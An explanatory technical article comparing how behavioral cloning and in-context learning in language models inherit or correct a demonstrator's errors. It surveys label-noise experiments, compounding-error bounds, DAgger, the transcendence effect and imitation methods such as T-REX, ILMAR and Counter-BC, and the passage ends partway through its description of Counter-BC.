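# Do in-context demonstrations pass on a demonstrator's errors as behavioral cloning does?

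## Demonstrations, behavioral cloning and in-context learning

A machine-learning system can learn a task from examples in two ways. Developers can train it to imitate the examples, which changes the system itself. If the system is a language model, a user can instead put the examples in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. Some of the examples may be wrong in either case, and those errors may affect the two methods differently.

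Suppose a prompt contains eight film reviews, each labeled POS or NEG, followed by a ninth with no label. "Amazing film!" is correctly labeled POS, but two of the eight labels are wrong, including the POS label on "Waste of time." Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave language models prompts of this form, with a short instruction to classify the sentiment.

A flexible classifier trained only on eight such reviews can fit all eight labels, including the wrong ones. With thousands of reviews and a quarter of the labels wrong at random, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, and the damage is often smaller than one might guess. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning (further training) three existing language models on Yelp reviews after reversing some of the labels. The smallest model, GPT-2, reached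 91.3% accuracy with clean labels, 90.7% with 20% of them reversed, 88.8% with 30% and 75.5% with 40%. Qwen2 fell much further, to 57.7% with 40% reversed. Llama-2 did slightly better with 30% reversed than with none, so the small differences probably mean little. In a two-way task, the labels carry no information when half are reversed, and when more than half are reversed they favor the wrong answer.

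A trained network can also get new cases right and still memorize the errors in its training data. *Planning to Learn* (2026) describes a network trained to recognize handwritten digits from data in which 30% of the labels are wrong. On the mislabelled images, the probability it gives to the wrong label falls early in training and then rises for the rest of it.

A language model that reads the prompt, by contrast, has already learned a good deal about film reviews. In Krishna Kumar's study, one eight-billion-parameter model correctly labelled about 90% of a standard set of review sentences without any examples. The two wrong labels may not change a language model's answer on the ninth review, they may make it less reliable in general, or the model may find a pattern in them. If both mislabelled reviews are of horror films and so is the ninth, the wrong label might even be the best guess at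 what the user wants.

### The basic terms

A demonstration is an example of a task being done, such as a review with its label, or a view of the road with the steering angle a driver chose. The demonstrator is the person, program or model that did the task.

Behavioral cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) to output the demonstrator's action. For example, a program can learn to steer from recorded pairs of road images and a driver's steering angles. A sentiment classifier is the one-step case, with the review as the situation and the label as the action. Behavioral cloning is appealing because people can often show what they cannot easily specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the robot learning survey *Physical AI* (2026).

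Accounts of behavioral cloning differ on how good the demonstrator has to be. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) bases cloning on the assumption that the expert acts optimally. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, allow the demonstrator to be any policy and judge the learner by how far its reward falls short of the demonstrator's, so an exact copy of a bad demonstrator counts as a success.

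In-context learning is adaptation to a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in the prompt, and compared the results with those from "zero-shot" prompts, which contained only an instruction. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three sentences of financial news. The first, about a 5% rise in revenue, is labeled "Positive", and the other two are labeled "Neutral" and "Negative". The model then has to label a fourth sentence, about an acquisition.

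The model's prior is what it would answer, or rate as likely, without the examples. If it answers NEG to "Waste of time." when given only the instruction, NEG is its prior for that review.

A model's prior and its use of examples depend partly on how developers built it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into pre-training on a huge body of data, which produces a base model, and post-training, which refines it. A base model continues text, so after "Review: Waste of time. Label:" it supplies whatever would probably come next. Instruction tuning trains it further on instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers "Classify this review" with a label rather than, for example, more instructions in the same style. A reasoning model has been trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs), to write out its thinking before it answers.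 The safety report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube", while the reasoning system considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on coffee.

### Kinds of error

"The examples contain mistakes" covers several different situations, and a learner that copes with one may fail at another.

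- A random error follows no pattern. The labeller's finger slipped on two reviews out of eight, and correct examples of the same kind usually outnumber the slips.
- A systematic error comes back every time in the same kind of case, as when the labeller marks every horror film NEG. More data from the same labeller does not dilute it.
- Flipped labels follow a fixed rule of exchange: NEG on every positive review, POS on every negative one.
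- Random labels come from a draw by chance and have no relation to the input.
- Faulty reasoning can end in a right answer. Someone who strikes out both sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct.
- Misconduct is a different matter again, because the demonstrator may be perfectly competent. A programmer who deletes a failing test so that the software passes has shown how to do something, only not something anyone should copy.

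"Random" and "wrong" labels can mean different things in different experiments. Min and colleagues drew each random label from the whole set of possible labels, so in a two-way task about half of their random labels were right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, used a noise level ε instead. With L possible labels, an example keeps its true label with probability 1 − ε and gets each of the others with probability ε/(L − 1). For two labels, ε = 1/2 gives random labels, and ε = 1 flips every label, which makes a coherent new task. For six labels, ε = 1 also makes every label wrong, but the labels are mostly noise and leave no rule to learn.

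Flipped labels may also be deliberate. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) points out that experimenters who randomize labels still want the true answer from the model, while those who flip labels want it to follow the new rule. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) includes a task with flipped labels, in which the model must reply "No" when a series of steps leads back to the starting point. A model that gives the true answer fails this task. But a model that passes it would do the wrong thing for a user who had swapped the labels by accident, and the demonstrations could be identical in both cases.

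### Inherited and compounding errors

An inherited error is a demonstrator's mistake that the learner reproduces. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that imitation methods that don't account for an expert's flaws will replicate them, so the quality of the demonstrations limits how well the learner can perform.

Compounding error can arise even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. A small mistake by the learner leads to a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, where the learner is more likely to make another. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot whose grasp is slightly misaligned, so that its cameras show something no demonstration contained. Foster and colleagues describe the same drift away from situations the demonstrator encountered and into ones where the learner imitates less accurately.

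Compounding errors and inherited errors need different remedies. Imitating the demonstrator more closely leaves fewer slips to compound, but it doesn't correct inherited errors and may well reproduce them more faithfully. Errors can't compound when a model labels a single review, because the task takes only one step. A language model in a long conversation is more like the robot, because its earlier answers stay in the text it reads.

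### Telling copying from confusion

The worry about examples in prompts is that the model will reproduce their errors. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) give the example of an inexperienced programmer who gives Codex, a code-writing model, some vulnerable code and is more likely to get vulnerable code back. The model has to infer from the context what the user is trying to write, but they suggest that "it also learns the pattern of user errors and reproduces it", much as gradient-based training reproduces errors in its labels.

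The claim that a model copies its demonstrator's errors is about which mistakes the model makes, so a fall in accuracy can't establish it. Accuracy also falls when a model is confused, and it can fall even when all the examples are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) took prompts with 32 labelled reviews and rewrote some of the reviews with negations ("I can't say … that this film is wonderful"), updating the labels to match. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell across several families of models, in some cases below their accuracy with no examples, even though the prompts contained no wrong labels to copy.

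Krishna Kumar separates three measures: accuracy, or agreement with the truth; agreement with the prior, which is the answer the same model gives without examples; and agreement with the demonstrated answer, which is the label that the pattern in the examples would assign. In a two-way task with flipped labels, accuracy and agreement with the demonstrated answer always add up to 100%, because any answer that is not POS is NEG. Every mistake therefore looks like copying, and a task needs at least three labels to distinguish copying from other mistakes.

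Three of the tasks in Krishna Kumar's study have at least three labels. One sorts news articles into four topics. The other two, SNLI and MNLI, have three labels each: the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral. All eight examples in the prompt were mislabelled by the same rotation: entailment pairs were labelled "neutral", neutral pairs "contradiction" and contradiction pairs "entailment". The table gives the answers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; the last two columns are calculated from the others.

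| Task | Accuracy without examples | True label | Demonstrated wrong label | Remaining wrong label | Share of mistakes that match the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 60.2% | 53.9% | 23.8% | 22.3% | 52% |
| MNLI | 60.9% | 58.9% | 27.0% | 14.1% | 66% |

The bad examples lowered accuracy by about six points on SNLI and two on MNLI. But the mistakes on SNLI split almost evenly between the two wrong labels, which is roughly what confusion would produce, while on MNLI two thirds of the mistakes match the demonstrations.

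Even the 27% figure for MNLI doesn't establish copying, because the model already got 39% of these questions wrong without examples. If it tends to mistake entailment for neutral anyway, many of its errors will match the rotated labels without copying. The missing baseline is how often it gave the demonstrated wrong label without examples. If it did so 26% of the time, the examples account for only one percentage point, but if it did so 13% of the time, they account for fourteen. The clearest evidence of copying comes from questions that the model answers correctly without examples but answers with the demonstrated wrong label when the examples are in the prompt.

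The prior is just as necessary for recognizing a correction. A right answer after wrong examples may only mean that the examples had no effect. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, though, the same model went from 40.6% accuracy without examples to 71.6% with eight flipped ones. It must have taken something useful from them, perhaps a better idea of what counted as "similar", while mostly not adopting their labels. (Krishna Kumar's own headline measure, the "semantic override rate", is less help. It counts answers that equal the true label and the flipped label at once, which no answer can do, so the reported value of exactly zero follows from the definition.)

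Experimenters can avoid part of the problem with the prior by choosing the wrong answer at random. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) did so with four-option science questions in which the user suggests an incorrect option. With three wrong options, a model unaffected by the suggestion should choose it in about a third of its mistakes, whichever wrong options it tends to favor. The share was 35% for the small model Gemma 2 2B, hardly above chance, and 89% for Qwen2.5 3B. Although a user's suggestion is not quite a demonstration, the same measure works for both, and Halawi and colleagues used a version of it to confirm that their models were copying.

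Counting how often a model's answers match the demonstrations can still mislead when every demonstration has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small base models eight examples all labelled "cat" and then a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. Nearly every answer agreed with the demonstrations, but the models may only have been repeating the one label in the prompt. When Liu used five nonsense words as labels instead, the models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". A test for copied errors therefore needs prompts that include every possible label in roughly equal numbers.

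## How behavioral cloning passes errors on

A clone copies its demonstrator's errors because copying them lowers its training loss. The usual choice is the log loss. Whenever the demonstrator took action a in situation x, the policy π incurs a penalty of log(1/π(a | x)), where π(a | x) is the probability it gives to that action. Training searches for the policy with the smallest total penalty over all the demonstrations:

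minimize Σ log(1/π(a | x))

The penalty is zero when the policy assigns the demonstrated action a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, regardless of whether the action was right.

Suppose a labeller gets a certain kind of review right 90% of the time. If the clone gives the right label a probability of q, its average penalty is

0.9 × log(1/q) + 0.1 × log(1/(1 − q))

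The derivative, −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.9, so the clone with the lowest loss is wrong a tenth of the time. A policy that put 99% on the right label would be more accurate, but its average penalty would be 0.47 instead of 0.33 (with natural logarithms), because it would be penalized heavily whenever the labeller made a mistake.

With any number of actions, the average log loss is also lowest when the policy's probabilities equal the demonstrator's. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that, with a finite set of demonstrations and no restriction on the policy, the policy with the lowest loss takes each action in a given situation exactly as often as the demonstrator did.

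*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction, the standard pre-training task for language models, as a special case of behavioral cloning. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). In this sense, a base model imitates everyone who wrote its training text, including their typos and misconceptions.

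The usual theoretical target is the demonstrator's own expected reward, which a learner can reach without copying the demonstrator's behavior. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers questions with a huge number of correct answers, such as a math problem whose solution people could word in millions of ways. Minimizing log loss trains a learner to reproduce the demonstrator's particular choice among them. The paper shows that this can fail where a learner that models only which answers are correct would succeed. Even then, the learner's target is the demonstrator's score minus a small margin.

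### Random and systematic errors

Now take two demonstrators who do a task in ten equally common situations and are each right 90% of the time. The first errs at random, 10% of the time in every situation. The second makes no mistakes in nine of the situations and always takes the same wrong action in the tenth. With enough demonstrations, log loss produces a nearly exact clone of each. The clone's accuracy then depends on how it picks its actions:

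| Demonstrator (90% right) | Clone samples its action | Clone takes its most likely action |
|---|---|---|
| Errs at random in every situation | 90% | 100% |
| Always errs in one situation | 90% | 90% |

A clone that samples its actions from the probabilities it learned is wrong as often as its demonstrator. A clone that always takes the most likely action avoids the first demonstrator's mistakes, because the right action has a probability of 0.9 in every situation. It still makes the second demonstrator's mistake, because it gives the wrong action a probability of 1 in the tenth situation. Correcting that mistake requires information from another source, such as ratings or rankings of the demonstrations.

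Classifiers normally output the label to which they assign the highest probability. This helps explain why, in the fine-tuning study on Yelp reviews, GPT-2 lost less than a point of accuracy after the experimenters reversed a fifth of its training labels.

Pooling several demonstrators can make systematic errors behave like random ones. Suppose ten demonstrators face ten equally common situations, and each always errs in a different one. Nine of them are right in every situation, so a clone of the whole group that takes its most likely action scores 100%, although each demonstrator scores 90%. If all ten err in the same situation, the clone scores only 90%.

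### Outplaying the demonstrators

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use this effect to explain how a model can outperform everyone who produced its training data. They begin with a case in which it can't. If every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any situation, the policy that minimizes log loss is the average of their distributions. When that policy samples, its expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's.

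Lowering the temperature changes this. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favors likelier options when it samples. In the usual scheme, a temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, 0.5 turns a 90–10 split into roughly 99–1, and near zero the model nearly always picks the most likely option. The clone's probabilities are the average of the demonstrators' votes, so its most likely action is the one with the most votes.

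Sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always taking the top-voted action would. Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling beats a single demonstrator who is right except for a fixed share of random answers. It also beats the best member of a group in which each member acts well in their own set of situations and randomly in the rest, as long as the test covers more than one of those sets.

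Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, using transformers with 50 million parameters and a collection of about a billion human games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The models learned to continue the written record of a game without being given the board position or any ratings. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

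At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at around 1500. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is consistent with the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

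The 1500 model did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked diversity, because a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. Moves in the 1500 data did vary less from player to player, as expected under this explanation. But the comparison covers only common positions, which leaves out most of the middle game, and Zhang and colleagues tested only three rating limits.

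A vote also fails when the voters share a misconception, as real people often do, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. But voting can be surprisingly powerful when errors are independent. The researchers simulated 100 demonstrators who each knew only 20% of a set of facts about fictional people and places, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs the demonstrators "wrote". The resulting model got more than 80% of the facts right when it gave its most likely answer, but stayed close to 20% at a temperature of 1. The true answer can get the most votes without a majority, because about 20 of the 100 demonstrators give it while the other 80 spread their votes over many different mistakes.

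Abreu and colleagues also found that a model can avoid shared misconceptions if people write more about subjects they know than about subjects they get wrong. The knowledgeable minority then writes most of the text on each subject.

### Compounding error

So far the clone has faced the same situations as its demonstrator, but in a task with many steps, its own actions affect what it faces next.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a clone to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a near-optimal planning program. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed how to get past one from right beside it. The clone often ended up right beside an obstacle and got stuck. More demonstrations didn't help, because they didn't show that situation either.

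Ross and Bagnell had already proved a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's, measured in the situations that the demonstrator encounters. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

clone's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + T²ε

The inherited errors are in the first term on the right, and the second term allows for compounding.

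The square arises because a slip can spoil later steps as well as its own. If a clone has a 1% chance of slipping at each of 50 steps and never recovers, every step from the first slip onward is bad. The first slip comes at step t with probability 0.01 × 0.99^(t − 1) and spoils 51 − t steps. Over all 50 steps, the expected number of bad steps is about 10.9, compared with 0.5 if each slip spoiled only its own step.

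Doubling the length of the task to 100 steps raises the first figure to about 37 but the second only to 1. The bound allows for 25 bad steps in the 50-step case, so it is loose here. But while slips are rare, the damage really does grow with roughly the square of the length. (Language models have their own version of the problem, self-conditioning, when their earlier mistakes stay in the context.)

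The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the demonstrator's answers in the situations that the learner actually reaches:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's own runs.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

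In a kart-racing game with a human demonstrator, a policy trained by plain behavioral cloning kept falling off the track and got no better with more laps of data. The laps were all very similar, so they gave the policy little training in recovering from mistakes. A policy trained with DAgger no longer fell off at all after 15 rounds.

With DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner's own policies reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a good driver could get the kart back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². But if one slip ruins the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow in proportion to T².

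DAgger doesn't remove errors inherited from the demonstrator. Its bound still includes the demonstrator's own cost, and a demonstrator with a systematic error will give the same wrong answer in each new situation where that error applies.

The learner may also put the demonstrator in unfamiliar situations. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes this difficulty in training one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher's advice is most relevant on text the student has written, but it may be unreliable when that text is too unlike the teacher's own.

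### Whether longer tasks are harder to clone

In the worst case, querying the demonstrator isn't worth the trouble. Rajaraman and colleagues considered N demonstrated runs of H steps each, in a task with |S| possible situations. They proved that for any learner there is some task in which it falls short of the demonstrator by at least a constant times |S|H²/N, even if it can query the demonstrator throughout N runs of its own. Some situations never come up in those runs, so the learner has to guess when it meets one later, and the proof uses a task in which wrong guesses compound.

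Plain cloning already achieves this rate when the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation. Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example shows only how badly a policy with error rate ε can perform, but cloning would learn that task perfectly from a single run.

Foster and colleagues proved what looks like the opposite result. For a deterministic demonstrator and n demonstrated runs, a clone trained with log loss falls short by at most

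8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. R is the largest total reward that a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula at all. For it to drop out completely, several things have to be true:

- One of the available policies matches the demonstrator exactly, an assumption known as realizability.
- The total reward doesn't grow with the length of the task, as when a run earns one point for success.
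- The logarithm of the number of policies doesn't grow with the length either. This is reasonable when one rule, or one set of network weights, serves every step.

A demonstrator whose actions vary at random is harder to match. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in general, but it still doesn't depend on the length under the same assumptions.

The two results are consistent. Rajaraman and colleagues allow a reward at every step, so R grows in proportion to H, and a separate rule for every step, so log|Π| does too. The product of R and log|Π| therefore grows as H². If all steps share one rule, the product grows only in proportion to H, and if the total reward is also fixed, it does not depend on H.

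The worked case above also still holds, because it fixed the slip rate at 1% per step. Foster and colleagues instead prove a limit on the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. With log loss and a shared rule, that limit depends on the number of runs, not their length. Longer runs contain more examples of the same rule, so the slip rate per step can fall as runs lengthen. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they put the rewards on a common scale and found that the clone's shortfall stayed flat or shrank slightly on longer tasks.

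Newer theory examines what happens when the assumptions fail. Realizability is likely to fail, since no model can exactly represent everyone who writes on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues show that minimizing log loss can then produce a much worse policy than the best one available, by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Better estimators exist in principle, but every objective that sums a loss over tokens has this weakness. They also prove that largely removing it is computationally hard even for a simple class of models, under a standard assumption from cryptography.

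Realizability also fails when the demonstrator can see something that the learner can't. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walking robots that saw only images to imitate demonstrators with access to the simulation's exact state. Imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added random noise to the robots' movements. They also found that demonstrators trained with extra noise sometimes produced better learners, so the demonstrator that performed best at the task wasn't always the best one to copy.

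Continuous actions cause a different problem. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues relies on the clone matching its demonstrator exactly, which is possible when the action is a word but not when it is a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the clone's error when acting on its own can exceed its error on the demonstrator's runs by a factor exponential in the number of steps. This can happen even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out small disturbances. The result applies to clones that are also smooth and deterministic, or nearly so. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations avoid the problem, and so can more complex policies, such as those that predict several actions at once.

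Robot developers already train policies to predict several actions at once, a technique called action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tests why it works. On a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose each action from an observation several steps old did at least as well as one that executed chunks. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues attribute this partly to less compounding error and partly to delays in human behavior, since what a person had seen ten steps earlier best predicted their action. In other settings chunking had a further benefit, because a chunked policy behaves like an ensemble of predictors that use observations of different ages. This ensemble averages out errors as the vote among chess players does, but the errors are the learner's own.

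### A noisy demonstrator and a clean standard

All of these guarantees compare the clone with the demonstrator, errors included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a harder target in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. Their demonstrator follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise takes an action from some noise distribution. The learner has to match the good policy, not the noisy demonstrator.

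When a learner has only recorded runs, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow roughly as (1 − η)^(−H), even if it is given an exact description of the noise. With 10% noise (η = 0.1) and 50 steps (H = 50), that is a factor of nearly 200, which is also the average number of runs needed to get one without noise. Voting worked in the ten-situation example because the demonstrations included every situation many times, but in a long task, few noisy runs stay on the right path long enough to reach its later situations.

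Querying the demonstrator in the situations the learner reaches reduces the number to a polynomial in H. Such queries can make an exponential difference here, though they may not help when the demonstrator is clean.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on small language models that added 31 numbers modulo 7, step by step. The demonstrator, another model, corrupted each token with 20% probability until its first error, then corrupted every token after that. The student learned nothing from plain cloning or from standard methods that query the demonstrator on the student's text. A modified method reached perfect accuracy. It differs mainly in that the student always writes its most likely token, rather than sampling one, before the demonstrator gives feedback. This probably matters because a single sampled error would make all later feedback useless.

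They also tried grade-school math problems, with a demonstrator whose accuracy they cut from about 60% to zero by raising its temperature to 4. One version of the new method still learned to solve some of the problems, while accuracy with cloning stayed at zero.

If the learner doesn't know what the noise is like, it may be impossible to tell the good policy from the errors. Sriraman and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the good policy is deterministic and that the noise never gives any one action a probability above ρ, with η(1 + ρ) < 1. This is equivalent to 1 − η > ηρ, so the right action is always more likely than any particular wrong one, which is the condition for winning a vote. The demonstrator who always errs in the tenth situation violates this condition because the right action never appears there.

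## How imitation learning corrects an imperfect demonstrator

Voting can't remove a mistake that all the demonstrators share. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* argues that an imitator needs a reward or some other correcting signal to remove such a mistake. Methods for learning from imperfect demonstrators differ mainly in where they get that signal.

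### Scores and rankings

People can often judge a performance they couldn't give themselves. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of professional basketball, where players lose the ball about 14 times a game. A fan who can't play can still recognize a bad pass.

Some imitation learning methods use confidence scores to correct for an imperfect demonstrator. An action's score, r, is the probability that it came from an optimal policy and not a worse one. If a share α of the demonstrated actions came from the optimal policy, Bayes' rule gives each action a weight of r/α. With α = 1/3, an action with a score of 1 gets a weight of 3, and one with a score of 1/6 gets a weight of 1/2. The weighted data then have the same distribution as data from the optimal policy alone.

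Wu and colleagues scored only 20% of the actions. One of their methods trains a classifier to predict the missing scores, then uses the scores to weight all the data. The other compares all the demonstrations with a blend of the learner's behavior and the estimated bad behavior. Because the blend already includes the bad behavior, it matches the demonstrations only if the learner's behavior is optimal.

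They tested both methods on simulated robots, using equal amounts of data from an optimal policy and two partly trained ones. Both did far better than the same type of imitation without scores, and the second came close to optimal performance on four tasks. Adding random noise to the scores made little difference on the one task where they tried it. However, the scores came from a classifier, and people might make scoring errors that are harder to handle.

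Weighting can only favor some demonstrated actions over others. If a demonstrator always errs in one situation, a perfect scorer will give every action demonstrated there a score of zero. The clone then doesn't learn the mistake, but it has no example of the right action.

Rankings can provide more than that. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use a ranking of whole runs to learn a reward function, a method they call T-REX. As *TROFI* (2025) explains, a neural network assigns a reward to each situation, and training adjusts the network until better runs have higher totals. If run B ranks above run A, and R(A) and R(B) are their predicted totals, the usual loss for the pair is

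log(1 + exp(R(A) − R(B)))

This loss is close to zero when B's total is well above A's, and large when the order is wrong. In practice, the network compares short segments of the runs. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that maximizes the learned reward.

Suppose three robots walk 10, 20 and 30 meters, and a person ranks them in that order. A reward that grows with distance fits the ranking, and a policy trained on it may walk 40 meters. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the learned policies clearly outperformed the demonstrations in every test with two of the three simulated robots. But other rewards may also fit the ranking. If the robots that walked further also leaned further forward, the learned reward might favor leaning, and a policy that maximizes it could fall over.

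### A small clean set

Fan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker*, start with a small set of expert demonstrations and a large mixed set that nobody has scored or ranked. Their method, ILMAR, puts a weight w on each term of the cloning loss:

minimize Σ w(x, a) × log(1/π(a | x))

If every weight is 1, this is plain cloning, and a clone of the labeller who is right 90% of the time minimizes the loss by giving the right label a probability of 0.9. If right labels had a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0.1, the loss would be lowest at a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 0.99.

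ILMAR finds its weights with a second network, the ranker, which estimates the probability that one action is better than another in the same situation. Training repeats these steps:

1. Compare each demonstrated action with the one the current policy would take. If the ranker gives the demonstrated action more than a 50% chance of being better, use that probability as its weight. Otherwise, set the weight to zero.
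2. Update the policy with the weighted loss.
3. Measure how well the updated policy predicts the expert's actions in the clean set, and adjust the ranker in the direction that would have improved those predictions.
4. Train the ranker on pairs whose order is safe to assume: the expert's actions are better than the policy's, and both are better than random ones.

Because demonstrations are compared with the current policy, a mediocre one can help early in training and be dropped later. Methods that keep only expert-like actions would discard it from the start.

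Fan and colleagues tested ILMAR on four simulated robots. The clean set was a single expert run. The mixed set had 400 more expert runs, plus 100, 400 or 1,600 worse runs from four partly trained policies. The table gives average scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100.

| Share of worse runs in the mixed set | Plain cloning | ILMAR |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.4 | 99.0 |
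| 50% | 89.3 | 97.5 |
| 80% | 71.0 | 93.2 |

Plain cloning loses almost nothing when a fifth of the runs are poor, but it loses 29 points when four fifths are. In the second case, the expert and the four worse policies each supply 400 runs, so the expert supplies no more than any other policy. ILMAR loses only about 7 points in that case. The next best method scored 77.3 on average, although one competing method beat ILMAR on two of the four robots.

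Both parts of the ranker's training contribute. When 80% of the runs were poor, ILMAR scored 87.8 without step 3. With step 3 but not step 4, it scored 58.6, worse than plain cloning. A single clean run apparently isn't enough to train the ranker without prior assumptions about which actions are better.

### Rewards from the environment

A learner that can try things out can discover which demonstrated actions were mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a small grid world that has a short path and a long path to the goal, of which only the long one was demonstrated. The paper's method, normalized actor-critic, learned the long path from the demonstrations, then found the short one once it could act and collect rewards. Another method, which kept an imitation term in its loss, never switched to the short path.

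The method learns a value for each action in each situation and chooses higher-valued actions more often. Standard value learning does badly on demonstrations alone because, when the data contain only good actions, it can't distinguish a good choice from a situation where any action would have worked. The normalized version raises the demonstrated action's value relative to the alternatives, so the policy follows the demonstrator until rewards favor another action. A penalty recorded in the demonstrations lowers the penalized action's relative value.

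Gao and colleagues also corrupted demonstrations in a racing game by having the demonstrating program take the action it rated worst 30%, 50% or 80% of the time. Performance dropped most with plain cloning and less with the method that has an imitation term, while normalized actor-critic still performed well. At 80%, a majority vote over the demonstrations would choose the worst action, but a learner can still tell from the rewards that it is a mistake.

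Starting from bad demonstrations has a drawback even when rewards are available. In Kadkol and Wong (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, a language model writes a rule-based policy for tasks such as finding a key and unlocking a door. A network pretrained on this policy's behavior tends to copy the policy's wrong actions and has to unlearn them later.

Kadkol and Wong instead learn which situations are promising, but not which actions to take. They clone the policy and measure how much reward usually follows each situation when the clone acts. They use that figure as the learner's starting value for every action in that situation, so the learner starts with no preference among the actions. The method still speeds up learning when they replace parts of the original policy with random actions.

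A learner can also decide as it learns whether to follow the demonstrator. The algorithm in *Going Beyond Expert Performance* compares its own performance with the quality of the expert's guidance, and relies on its own experience when the expert has nothing useful to add.

### Assuming that the intended action is close by

Many collections of demonstrations come with no scores, clean runs or rewards. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, instead assume that the action a person meant to take is close to the one they took. For example, someone who hits an air hockey puck off-center probably meant to hit it in the middle.

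Their method, Counter-BC, surrounds each demonstrated action a with a set of alternatives, C, containing every action within a distance Δ of it. The loss is

Σ over demonstrations (x, a) of Σ over a′ in C of R(x, a′) × log(1/π(a′ | x))

R(x, a′) estimates how likely it is that a′ was the intended action. In plain cloning, the set C contains only the demonstrated action a, and R is 1. Weighting methods change R but leave C the same, so they can ignore a bad action but can't replace it with a better one nearby.

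Counter-BC gets R from the policy it is training:

1. Before training, sample some alternative actions within Δ of each demonstrated one.
2. Calculate the current policy's probability for each alternative.
3. Divide these probabilities by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1. The results are the values of R.
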